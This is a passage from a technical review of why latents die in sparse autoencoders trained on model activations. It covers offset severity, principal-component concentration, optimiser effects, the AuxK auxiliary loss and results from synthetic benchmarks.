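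Simon and colleagues found that layers with many dead latents have a few dimensions like this, with large and nearly constant values. The outliers best known from work on compressing language models are different, since those are spikes on individual tokens. To measure the constant kind, they define outlier severity as

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension, and no longer the activation function. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the scaling factor in ghost gradients.) In their comparison GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1 and AlphaFold3 a $\gamma$ of about 15.

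### The share of latents that are always negative

Encoder rows start as random unit vectors. In high dimensions, the dot product of such a row with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ across latents. By a similar argument, a typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of $s = \|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens.

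A latent with a shift of $-t$ has a positive pre-activation only on a token whose signal exceeds $t$. If the signal is normal, the chance of this on one token is $1-\Phi(t/s)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. Over $N$ tokens, the expected number of positive pre-activations is $N\,[1-\Phi(t/s)]$. Simon and colleagues draw the line between living and dead where this number equals one, which gives

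$$t = C\,s, \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N).$$

For 100,000 samples, $C \approx 4.26$. The dead latents are those whose shift is below $-C\,s$, and their share is

$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C\,\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}}{\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels, so the same formula applies to AlphaFold3 with 384 dimensions and to models with 4,096.

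The share is one in 100,000 at $\gamma=1$ and about 30% at $\gamma=8$. It approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The number of samples has little effect. At $\gamma=8$, the share is 32% when tested on 10,000 samples and 28% when tested on a million. The choice of window makes a far larger difference for latents that work but fire rarely.

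By symmetry, at $\gamma=8$ another 30% of the latents have a positive pre-activation on practically every token. In a ReLU SAE these latents almost always fire, so they count as alive even though they don't distinguish one input from another. Only about 40% of the dictionary responds to the input.

### Adding TopK selection

In a TopK SAE a latent must also be among the $k$ largest. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ from one latent to another by much more than the signal can move any one of them, so roughly the same $k$ latents have the largest pre-activations on every token. The value needed for selection is then nearly constant. It is the level that a share $k/n$ of the shifts exceed,

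$$t_k\,\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

A latent never fires if its shift plus $C\,s$, the largest signal it can expect, stays below that level. The share of latents for which this holds is

$$P(\text{never selected}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This share includes the always-negative latents, since a latent that never rises above zero never reaches a positive level either. With $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the two formulas give:

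| $\gamma$ | Always negative | Never selected, including always negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | formula unreliable |
| 4 | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 20 | 42% | 98.6% |
| Limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, because at lower values the same latents do not dominate on every token. In the limit of large $\gamma$, only the 64 latents best aligned with the mean ever fire.

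The second column minus the first is the share of latents that AuxK with ReLU can train. At $\gamma=8$ this is 67% of the dictionary, and another 30% are dead latents that it cannot train. Published counts don't always separate these two groups. Simon and colleagues sometimes report the total as "dead-by-TopK", but for one layer of the genomic model Evo1 they list the groups separately, with 17% always negative and 79% sometimes positive but never selected.

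The formula also implies that widening the dictionary adds few live latents when $\gamma$ is high. At $\gamma=4$ and $k=64$, about 720 of 8,192 latents are alive at the start. With 1,048,576 latents, $t_k$ rises to 3.84 and about 2,900 are alive, so 128 times the width gives only four times as many live latents.

### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on artificial 50-dimensional activations, made by combining 5 of 100 known directions and adding a constant to one dimension. Dead latents increased with the constant at every step. When they kept the mean fixed and varied the spread, the results fell on the same curves, so the death rate depends on the ratio of the mean to the spread, not on the mean alone.

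They then measured $\gamma$ and the initial death rate on 454 layers across 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. With no fitted parameters, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for always-negative latents and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK latents. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that $\gamma$ puts the layers in exactly the order of their death rates.) This is strong evidence that $\gamma$ predicts death rates in SAEs with random weights, but the number of dead latents after training also depends on how many recover, and recovery can take very long when the mean is large.

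The correlations depend on how $\gamma$ is measured. Multiplying one token's activation by ten multiplies all its pre-activations by ten without changing their signs or order. But a few tokens with very large activations inflate $\|\sigma\|$ and make $\gamma$ look smaller than it effectively is. Simon and colleagues therefore rescale each token before computing $\gamma$, but train the SAE on the original activations. On the vision model DINOv3-7B, rescaling raised $\gamma$ by a factor of up to 16.9. Without rescaling, layers with higher $\gamma$ tended to have fewer dead latents (rank correlation $-0.61$).

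The formula for always-negative latents overcounts them when the signal has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. The largest of 100,000 normal values is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. On layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model, the median maximum over 5,000 random directions was 8.0. A latent with a shift of $-6$ standard deviations is dead according to the formula but still fires on a few tokens in that layer. As a result, some layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M with $\gamma$ between 5 and 15 had 5–15% fewer always-negative latents than the formula gives, so Simon and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. The latents that fire only because of the heavy tails are still close to dead, since they get a gradient only on those few tokens.

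### Variance in a few directions

Subtracting the mean removes the shift and so prevents the deaths it causes. But when Simon and colleagues did this on Evo1, 73% of latents still never fired at initialisation, and about 58% were dead after training. These activations have 4,096 dimensions, but 99% of their variance lies along 4 principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most.

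Suppose nearly all the variation is along one component, and a token's position on it is $m$. Three latents have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and $-0.1$ on that component, and $k=1$:

| Position | Latent A (0.3) | Latent B (0.2) | Latent C (−0.1) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m=10$ | 3 | 2 | −1 | A |
| $m=-10$ | −3 | −2 | 1 | C |

B never fires, because A is larger whenever B is positive. C does fire, although its pre-activation has only a quarter of B's variance. Variance also predicted death only roughly on Evo1. The median variance of live latents was 2.9 times that of dead ones, but some low-variance latents survived and some with moderate variance died.

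If all the variance were along a single component, the same $k$ latents would be selected for every positive $m$ and another $k$ for every negative $m$. With $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$, 128 latents would be alive and the other 98.4% dead, even with no offset. These dead latents would have positive pre-activations on about half the tokens, so AuxK can at least reach them.

A milder version of the problem appears in language models. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of activations, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial part of the variation. Attention layers move information between tokens and add their outputs to the residual stream, the model's running state. The effective rank of these outputs was about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for the residual stream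 and for the outputs of MLPs, the other main kind of layer.

Both papers compute effective rank as the exponential of an entropy, but from different quantities, so their percentages are not comparable. Wang and colleagues use singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, while Simon and colleagues use eigenvalues, which are variances. For two components with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the effective rank is 1.36 using singular values and 1.06 using eigenvalues. Simon and colleagues report an effective rank for Evo1 of 0.07% of the dimensions.

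Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. With 32,768 latents, and a latent counted as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, the dead shares were:

| Activations | Effective rank | 32 active latents | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
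| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.12% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

At every sparsity level, attention outputs have many more dead latents than the residual stream. Effective rank explains much less of the variation in dead latents within each group. For example, the residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet with 32 active latents, the share of dead latents is 45.7% in one and 0.26% in the other.

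Wang and colleagues call the causal mechanism unresolved. Their encoder does not subtract a bias from the input, and the encoder bias starts at zero, so a constant offset in the attention outputs would also have killed latents in these runs. The results in the table may therefore reflect both geometric causes.

### Whitening and active-subspace initialisation

Whitening rotates the centred activations so that each principal component has its own coordinate, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. All directions then have a variance of 1, so a random encoder row gains no advantage from its direction. Simon and colleagues whitened Evo1's activations by degrees, replacing each variance $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-a}$ and raising $a$ from 0 (no change) to 1 (full whitening). The share of latents that were dead initially fell steadily from 73% and reached zero at about $a=0.6$.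 Full whitening reduced it to zero on every model in the study. Dividing the original dimensions by their standard deviations, without the rotation, only reduced the share on Evo1 to 49%, because the dimensions remained correlated.

Whitening also makes the reconstruction loss weight all components equally, even if one had a thousandth of another's variance, so the SAE may use latents for directions that hardly matter to the model. Simon and colleagues cite a study by Saraswatula and Klindt that found better latents after whitening, so the reweighting is not necessarily harmful.

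Active-subspace initialisation changes the starting weights rather than the data. Wang and colleagues draw random decoder columns, project them onto the top principal components (768 of 4,096 in most of their experiments) and copy the result to the encoder rows, so no latent starts in a direction where the data barely vary. The projection may also reduce the shift $w_i\cdot\mu$, because it removes any part of an encoder row that points along a constant offset outside those components.

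On the attention output of layer 15, with $k=50$ and 32,768 latents, a plain TopK SAE ended with about 16,144 dead latents, one with AuxK ended with 55, and one with active-subspace initialisation ended with 4. Their normalised MSEs were 0.334, 0.322 and 0.317. On layer 7 the dead counts were 25,836, 98 and 5,308, in the same order. The initialisation left far more latents dead there than AuxK did but still gave a lower error, 0.289 against 0.298. Where the latents start can apparently matter more for reconstruction than how many survive.

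The method does not work on Evo1. One component dominates so strongly that projecting onto 768 components leaves the competition among latents just as unequal. Simon and colleagues got low death rates only by projecting onto one or two components, which puts every latent on the same line or plane and defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

They suggest whitening when the effective rank, as they compute it, is below about 2% of the dimensions. Their measurements fit this rule only loosely. Three of the eight models whose worst layer has an effective rank below 2% had almost no dead latents left after centring. DINOv2-L had 2.3% dead latents at an effective rank of 1.30%, while ESM3 had 20.8% at 1.44%. Counting dead latents in a randomly initialised SAE takes about as little compute as calculating the effective rank, and it measures the problem directly.

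### Instability of the sparse code

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, emphasise the L1 penalty and the similarity between decoder columns. For a fixed dictionary, each activation has an ideal code, which minimises reconstruction error plus the penalty. Finding this code is a classical statistical problem known as the LASSO. An SAE's encoder has to approximate the solution with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

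This is difficult when decoder columns are nearly parallel. If two columns of length one are 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart and the penalty is very small, the ideal code is close to $(1,0)$ for an activation equal to the first column and close to $(0,1)$ for one equal to the second. These codes are 1.41 apart, 14 times the distance of 0.1 between the activations. To reproduce them, the first latent's pre-activation must fall from about 1 to zero or below over that distance, which requires an encoder row of length at least 10.

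Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps weights too small to follow such jumps, so the encoder pushes the pre-activations of the unstable latents below zero. They prove results about the stability of the ideal code, but they do not prove that an unstable code leads to dead latents.

Their remedy combines two penalties, as the elastic net does in statistics:

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i u_i z_i + \lambda_2 \|z\|_2^2 .$$

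The squared penalty makes the ideal code more stable. Each weight $u_i$ is smaller when the running average of its latent's activation is higher, so the L1 penalty shrinks active latents less and less active ones more. This would kill any latent that starts with low activation, so all weights stay at 1 for the first 4,000 steps.

The paper proves three theorems:

1. With the set of active latents and the weights $u_i$ held fixed, the curvature of the loss in the active latents is at least $2\lambda_2$. It can therefore never be flat in any direction, even if decoder columns are parallel.
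2. For a fixed dictionary and fixed weights, the ideal code moves at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times as far as the activation.
3. As training continues, the ideal code uses exactly the latents that represent real directions, without L1 shrinkage. This requires every real latent to have an average activation above some positive constant, the running averages to converge to the true averages, and the L1 penalty to vanish for real latents while growing without limit for the others.

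The second theorem gives little protection at the setting used in practice. With $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, as in the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the bound is about 35, so the factor of 14 in the example is well within it. The third theorem's assumptions exclude much of the problem. A useful latent that dies early has a running average near zero, which violates the second assumption, and the code caps $u_i$ at 10, so the penalty is bounded. Unneeded latents also stop activating under the theorem, so it does not guarantee a dictionary without dead latents.

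To test the idea, Chaudhry and colleagues built artificial activations from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. When they mixed a large shared component into every direction to make the directions highly similar, a TopK SAE ended with 97.7% of its latents dead and the elastic-net SAE with 40.9%. But the active coefficients were all positive, so the shared component also gave the activations a large constant offset. This setup has a $\gamma$ of about 9, for which the formula of Simon and colleagues gives 95% dead before any training, with $k=16$ and $n=1{,}024$. With no shared component, $\gamma$ is about 0.1, and few latents died. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether similar directions or the offset killed the latents.

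The results on language models have no such artificial offset, and they are mixed. On Pythia 70M with about 16 active latents, TopK had fewer dead latents than the elastic net, 2.3% against 6.6%. With about 32 active the order reversed, at 13.9% against 1.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents, the elastic net kept more latents alive at every sparsity but reconstructed much less well:

| Active latents (approx.) | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
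|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

In the first row, the elastic-net SAE had nearly four times as many live latents as the TopK baseline but explained less than half as much variance. The baseline did not use AuxK, so the comparison does not show whether the elastic net is a better remedy than AuxK.

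It is also unclear why more latents survived. Chaudhry and colleagues credit the weights $u_i$, which they describe as penalising the most active latents most, but their formula gives these latents the smallest weights. The squared penalty is a more likely cause. If two identical latents share an activation of 1 equally, their squared penalty is $0.25+0.25=0.5$, while a single latent with the whole activation would have a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore favours spreading activity over similar latents, whether or not the extra latents detect anything new.

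The theories also cover different SAEs. The formulas of Simon and colleagues describe TopK and ReLU SAEs with random weights and zero biases. They should nearly fit JumpReLU too if its thresholds start close to zero, as they did in the paper's runs (at 0.001). The theorems of Chaudhry and colleagues concern the ideal code under an L1 or elastic-net penalty. They don't apply to TopK, although the paper's experiments use TopK as the baseline. The offset theory is therefore more relevant to the TopK SAEs that most often use AuxK, and it is also better tested on them.

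### How training kills live latents

Centring and whitening do not protect a latent once training starts. Suppose a latent has a decoder column of length one, and let $r$ be the amount of its direction that the other latents leave unreconstructed on some token. The loss $\|e\|_2^2+\lambda z$ is lowest when the latent's value $z$ is $r-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. If $r$ is never above 0.3, a penalty of $\lambda=0.4$ limits the latent to at most 0.1, and $\lambda=0.8$ pushes it to zero on every token. Its gradient then vanishes, so lowering $\lambda$ later does not revive it.

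Simon and colleagues saw this in a ReLU SAE trained on activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. After centring, the offset left no latents dead at the start of training, but about 80% died during training with an L1 coefficient of 0.1. They add that gradually lowering $k$ in a TopK SAE can have the same effect.

A large learning rate can kill a latent by overshooting. Adam's first update moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates of size about 1, a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ can therefore change a pre-activation by about 4 in one step. A random encoder row of length one produces pre-activations with a typical size of 1. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the change is about 0.04. If the activations share a large mean, a step that lowers the pre-activation on one token also lowers it on most others,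 and the latent can stop activating on all tokens after a single step.

The measurements are less clear than the mechanism. Simon and colleagues write that on synthetic data, changing the learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, with or without preprocessing. But according to the caption of the figure they cite, the share in centred SAEs stayed below 6% at every learning rate tested.

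Adam's running averages fade while a latent is silent, which also harms latents that fire rarely. Wang and colleagues used the common settings, under which each new gradient contributes 10% to the average gradient and 0.1% to the average squared gradient. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so the first firing after a long silence moves a weight by $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}\approx 3.2$ times the learning rate. The average gradient takes many steps to fade, so even if the latent doesn't fire again, the weight keeps moving in the same direction, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate. If this movement lowers the pre-activation, one firing may be enough to silence the latent again.

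SparseAdam, a variant of Adam, updates its moving averages and the weights only where the gradient is nonzero, so the averages don't decay and the weights don't drift while a latent is inactive. Wang and colleagues combined it with active-subspace initialisation in SAEs with about a million latents, trained on attention outputs. Dead latents fell from 87% with plain TopK to below 1%. The initialisation alone left many latents dead at that width, so SparseAdam accounts for part of the improvement.

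## Synthetic experiments: how dead latents recover and what AuxK adds

A latent that starts out dead can recover during training. The reason is hard to find on a real model, because all the weights change at once and nobody knows which directions the SAE should find. With synthetic activations, the experimenter can choose the true directions, set $\gamma$ to any value, and freeze one part of the SAE while the rest trains.

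Simon and colleagues did this with the 50-dimensional data from their test of the formulas. The SAE has 100 latents, one for each true direction, and $k=5$, the number of directions active in each sample. Training lasts up to 2 million steps of 4,096 samples each, and the recovery curves average over 10 random seeds. AuxK has its usual weight of $1/32$ and applies ReLU to the dead latents. It counts a latent as dead after 256,000 samples without firing, or about 63 steps, close to the 76 steps that Gao and colleagues used.

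Every true direction is active in 5% of the samples, so a latent that detected one would fire about 5,000 times on the 100,000 held-out samples used for the final count of dead latents. A working latent therefore can't be counted as dead just because it fires rarely.

### Two recovery pathways

At $\gamma=20$, the formulas from the previous section predict that about 42 of the 100 latents start out negative on every sample. Another 51 are positive on some samples but never among the five largest, which leaves 7 or 8 alive. Simon and colleagues trained this SAE in three ways: normally, with the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ frozen, and with AuxK.

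The dead-by-TopK latents became active again within about 200,000 steps in all three conditions. Their weights receive no gradient from the ordinary loss, and the frozen run rules out the bias as the main cause, so the recovery must come from changes in the live latents. As training lowers the live latents' pre-activations, the fifth-largest value on each sample falls, and latents that used to lie just below it enter the top five.

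This cannot help an always-negative latent, which needs a pre-activation above zero regardless of the other latents. Its encoder row and encoder bias don't change, so only a change in $b_{\text{pre}}$ can raise its pre-activation $w\cdot(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}$. In the normal run, the number of always-negative latents kept falling slowly through the remaining 1.8 million steps without quite reaching zero. With $b_{\text{pre}}$ frozen, the latents that started out always negative never revived, and their highest pre-activations did not change during training.

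The formula for always-negative latents can also estimate how much of the mean the bias has to learn. Suppose $b_{\text{pre}}$ has absorbed a share $\beta$ of the mean $\mu$. The shift of a latent that has never fired is then $1-\beta$ times its original size, as if outlier severity were $(1-\beta)\gamma$. Simon and colleagues measured $\beta$ during training:

- At $\gamma\le5$, the bias learned about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps.
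- At $\gamma\approx20$, it had learned about 90% after 2 million steps. The effective $\gamma$ is then 2, at which only about 2% of latents should still be always negative.
- At $\gamma\ge30$, it had learned only 50–70% after 2 million steps. Even 70% at $\gamma=30$ leaves an effective $\gamma$ of 9, at which 32% should still be always negative.

In the experiments, 75–90% of all latents were still dead after 2 million steps at $\gamma\ge30$. That is far more than 32%, because training also pushes below zero some latents that did not start there.

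### Why the bias learns slowly

When an input dimension has a large offset, a small change to its encoder weight shifts the pre-activation much more than the same change to the bias does. If the dimension is always near 1,000, changing the weight by 0.01 moves the pre-activation by about 10, whereas changing $b_{\text{pre}}$ by 0.01 removes only 0.01 of the offset. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ the weight change takes about 100 steps, while the bias would need 10 million steps to cover the whole offset.

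Simon and colleagues tested this by holding $\gamma$ at 20 and varying the length of the mean from 10 to 200. The ratio of the gradient on the encoder weights to the gradient on the encoder bias grew in proportion to that length. They also trained with SignSGD, an optimiser that moves every parameter by the same amount on each step. The latents still learned to reconstruct the mean within a few thousand steps at every length. After a million steps, the bias had learned about 60% of the mean at length 10 and almost none of it at length 200.

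The second obstacle is that the latents learn to reconstruct the mean themselves. Once they do, the error no longer points consistently in that direction, and the bias loses the gradient that was moving it toward the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights at $\gamma=20$ and trained only the bias, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it was still at 87% after a million steps.

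### Collateral death

During the first 200,000 steps at $\gamma=20$, while the dead-by-TopK latents are coming back, the number of always-negative latents goes up. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death and trace it to the following sequence:

1. The latents best aligned with the mean fire on every sample and learn to reconstruct it. Their decoder columns have a fixed length of one, so their activations have to grow, which raises the value a latent needs to be among the $k$ largest.
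2. Once these latents have captured the mean, their activations shrink and this selection threshold collapses.
3. Latents whose positive pre-activations were too small before can now fire.
4. The other pre-activations that training is pushing down don't all stop above zero. Some latents end up negative on every sample, where the ordinary loss cannot reach them.

Simon and colleagues partly attribute the shrinking in step 2 to the bias taking over the mean. That can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold collapses on the same schedule when the bias is frozen. Another possible cause is redundancy. If five latents share a mean of length 100 equally, and their decoder columns all point along it, each needs an activation of 20, so the threshold is 20. But a single latent could carry all 100, leaving the other four to represent only what varies between samples. Their activations would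 be around 1, and the threshold would fall to about that level.

Collateral death becomes more common as $\gamma$ grows. These are the changes during the collapse, in percentage points of the dictionary:

| $\gamma$ | Fall in dead-by-TopK | Rise in always negative | Ratio of rise to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 25 | almost none | 0.04 |
| 8 | 61 | almost none | −0.03 |
| 14 | 52 | 15 | 0.29 |
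| 30 | 32 | 31 | about 1.0 |

At $\gamma=20$ the ratio is 0.50. The small negative value at $\gamma=8$ means that slightly more latents left the always-negative group than joined it. At $\gamma=30$ the total dead count hardly changes, even though latents equal in number to nearly a third of the dictionary have moved from one kind of death to the other.

The geometry suggests why a large offset makes this worse. A latent responds to its input only if its shift lies within about 4.3 standard deviations of its signal on either side of zero, and below that range it is always negative. A typical initial shift is $\gamma$ standard deviations, so the range is $8.5/\gamma$ typical shifts wide, or 4.3 at $\gamma=2$ and 0.43 at $\gamma=20$. At large $\gamma$, a latent coming down from a high positive shift therefore has a much narrower range to stop in, and a large update can carry it past that range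 to where it is always negative. Simon and colleagues did find more collateral death at very high learning rates and less at very low ones.

The bias can also push newly dead latents further from recovery. As $b_{\text{pre}}$ moves towards the mean, it raises the pre-activations of latents that point away from the mean, which slowly revives those that started negative, but it lowers the pre-activations of latents that point towards the mean. Latents that had just dropped below zero kept sinking in the normal run, while in the frozen run they stopped near zero.

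### What AuxK changes

AuxK with ReLU gives an always-negative latent no gradient, yet at $\gamma=20$ it reduced the number of always-negative latents. Simon and colleagues compared runs with and without AuxK at $\gamma$ values of 8, 14, 20, 30 and 50, and the bias learned at almost the same speed in each pair. So although the auxiliary gradient can also flow through $b_{\text{pre}}$, helping the bias learn the mean does not appear to explain the reduction. At $\gamma=20$, the dead-by-TopK latents also took about as long to return with AuxK as without it.

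AuxK prevented collateral death, keeping the ratio in the table near zero up to $\gamma=20$. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the gradient that AuxK gives to silent latents whose pre-activations are still positive. This gradient pulls a latent's activation towards $e\cdot v$, the amount of its decoder direction that is missing from the reconstruction (see the worked step in the section on revival methods). If that amount is positive, the pull keeps the pre-activation above zero until the threshold has fallen far enough for the latent to fire.

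AuxK can only do this for latents it has flagged. A live latent whose pre-activations are falling gets no auxiliary gradient until it has been inactive for about 63 steps. If its pre-activations are negative on every sample by then, AuxK with ReLU is too late to help. This may partly explain why the protection fails at higher $\gamma$. From about $\gamma=25$, AuxK could no longer prevent collateral death, and at $\gamma=30$ the ratio was near 1 with or without it. Simon and colleagues attribute the failure to the steeper fall of the threshold and the larger shifts in pre-activations.

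The bias estimates help explain why AuxK matters most at $\gamma$ of 10–20. At $\gamma=20$ the bias eventually revives nearly all the latents that were born negative, so those still dead late in training are mostly collateral deaths, which AuxK prevents. At $\gamma=30$ roughly a third of the dictionary was born negative and stays negative, and AuxK doesn't prevent the collateral deaths either.

In these runs, ordinary training causes the deaths, and an auxiliary loss with a weight of $1/32$ reduces them. This is evidence against the idea that AuxK at its usual strength must set off a cascade by disturbing the live latents. The experiments did not compare different weights, so we don't know whether a stronger auxiliary loss would protect more latents or start to kill some.

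Changing the activation function in the auxiliary pass could extend AuxK to the always-negative group. The leaky ReLU used in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* gives these latents a gradient. (The paper preferred it to softplus, a smooth alternative to ReLU, because softplus also changes the positive values.) But that gradient may be too weak to overcome a large negative shift, particularly if it is scaled down by both a small slope and a weight of $1/32$.

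### Baseline, AuxK and mean-centring at γ = 40

If training moves the bias towards the mean too slowly, the simplest remedy is to initialise the bias at the mean, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean from the activations. Simon and colleagues compared this mean-centring with a plain TopK SAE and with AuxK at $\gamma=40$.

The plain SAE did not recover within 2 million steps, or about 8 billion samples. The mean-centred SAE had almost no dead latents at any point, and its reconstruction error was about a tenth as large. AuxK reached a similarly low dead count, but only after the threshold collapsed at around 800,000 steps.

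To measure whether the latents had found the true directions, Simon and colleagues took the highest cosine similarity between each true direction and any decoder column, then averaged these values. The average was 0.97 with mean-centring and 0.38 for the plain SAE. In 50 dimensions, the best match among 100 random columns has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so if the plain SAE had the default 100 latents, it had learned very little about the true directions. Judged by the number of dead latents alone, AuxK does nearly as well as mean-centring, but these scores don't show whether the latents it revived found the true directions.

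AuxK's recovery at $\gamma=40$ is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Close to half of the latents should start out always negative, AuxK gives them no gradient, and it doesn't make the bias learn faster. In a second experiment at the same $\gamma$, with 8,192 latents and $k=64$, AuxK left more than 84% of latents dead at every learning rate except the highest, and the plain SAE did no better. Mean-centring kept dead latents below 6% and the match at 0.98 or above across two orders of magnitude in learning rate.

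The difference in width may explain the conflict, but the learning rate may too. A higher rate lets the bias move further in the same number of steps, and the one exception among the wide SAEs used the highest rate. Until someone runs both widths at matched learning rates, the successful AuxK run is weak evidence that AuxK can overcome a severe offset. The failure in the wider SAE is more relevant to large dictionaries, though even that experiment is odd because it uses 8,192 latents for 100 true directions, so a dictionary with 94% of its latents alive must contain many duplicates or blends.

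### Dead latents in SynthSAEBench

Latents also die in synthetic data without a large offset. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger benchmark, with 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions. The directions are active in anywhere from 0.05% to 40% of samples. Many of them form trees, in which a concept such as a dog breed can be active only when its parent concept is, and concepts with the same parent are never active together. The added constant has a length of 0.5, while the activations have an average length of 28. Estimated roughly from the firing rates, $\gamma$ is about 0.2, so the offset theory predicts almost no dead latents.

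Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, with five seeds for each setting, and varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45. Each sample has about 34 active directions, but the data contains more directions than 4,096 latents can represent. According to the benchmark's documentation, Decode Research's *synth sae bench*, about 25 of the active directions are among the 4,096 most frequent. An SAE that averages only 15 active latents therefore has to leave out many directions that its dictionary could represent.

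At this lowest setting, dead latents increased in BatchTopK SAEs despite AuxK, and increased more in Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many of the latents counted as dead still fired occasionally, but far less often than once per dead-latent window. They suggest that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima, solutions that small changes to the weights cannot improve.

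Rare features are a less plausible explanation for rarely firing latents here than in a language model, because even the least common true direction in the benchmark is active about once in 2,000 samples, or once every two batches of 1,024. A latent that goes much longer without firing can't be reliably detecting any single direction. AuxK may be reviving such latents just often enough for them to fire occasionally, without making them lastingly useful for reducing the main loss.

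### An auxiliary loss for nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAEs in the benchmark contain four nested dictionaries of the first 128, first 512, first 2,048 and all 4,096 latents. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the SAE to put general concepts first. Ordinary AuxK gives every dead latent the full SAE's error as its target, which can be wrong for a latent near the front.

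Suppose the first dictionary reconstructs the earlier activation $(3,1)$ as $(3,0)$, and a later latent outside that dictionary adds the missing $(0,1)$. The full SAE has no error, so ordinary AuxK trains a dead latent in the first dictionary to output zero, even though that latent could have learned to provide the $(0,1)$ that the first dictionary still lacks.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute a separate auxiliary loss for each nested dictionary $m$:

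$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m}=s_m\,\big\|\hat e_m-(x-\hat x_m)\big\|_2^2,\qquad s_m=\min\!\left(\frac{|D_m|}{k_{\text{aux}}},\,1\right).$$

Here $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. $D_m$ contains the dead latents in dictionary $m$ that are not in the next smaller dictionary, and $\hat e_m$ is the output of the top $k_{\text{aux}}$ of them. The code detaches the error $x-\hat x_m$.

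The factor $s_m$ weakens the loss when few latents are dead. With $k_{\text{aux}}=384$, half the number of dimensions, 20 dead latents among the first 128 give a factor of about 0.05. Even if all 128 were dead, the factor would be only a third. So although the smallest dictionary gets a better target, its auxiliary loss has less weight.

This version produced better SAEs with fewer dead latents than ordinary AuxK, especially when few latents could be active, but dead latents still increased at 15 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think Matryoshka SAEs do worse at 15 because of dead latents rather than a basic flaw in the design. With more active latents, these SAEs were the best in the benchmark at detecting the true directions. Their F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, peaked at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the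 correct answers reached 0.974 on the most frequent directions.

JumpReLU SAEs were very sensitive to initialization. With Anthropic's default settings, about 200 of the 4,096 latents were dead. Raising both the initial thresholds and the initial length of the latents' weight vectors from 0.1 to 0.5 eliminated most of these. Replacing the pre-act loss with AuxK further reduced the number of dead latents and gave a slightly better SAE at every sparsity level.

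Two other designs had no dead latents and used no auxiliary loss. One was the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, as long as the penalty increased gradually early in training. The other was the Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time, choosing whichever best matches the remaining error. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction of any design but was poor at finding the true directions, so keeping every latent alive is evidently not enough to get a good dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the directions more tightly by reducing the number of dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its match to those directions got worse.

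### From synthetic data to real activations

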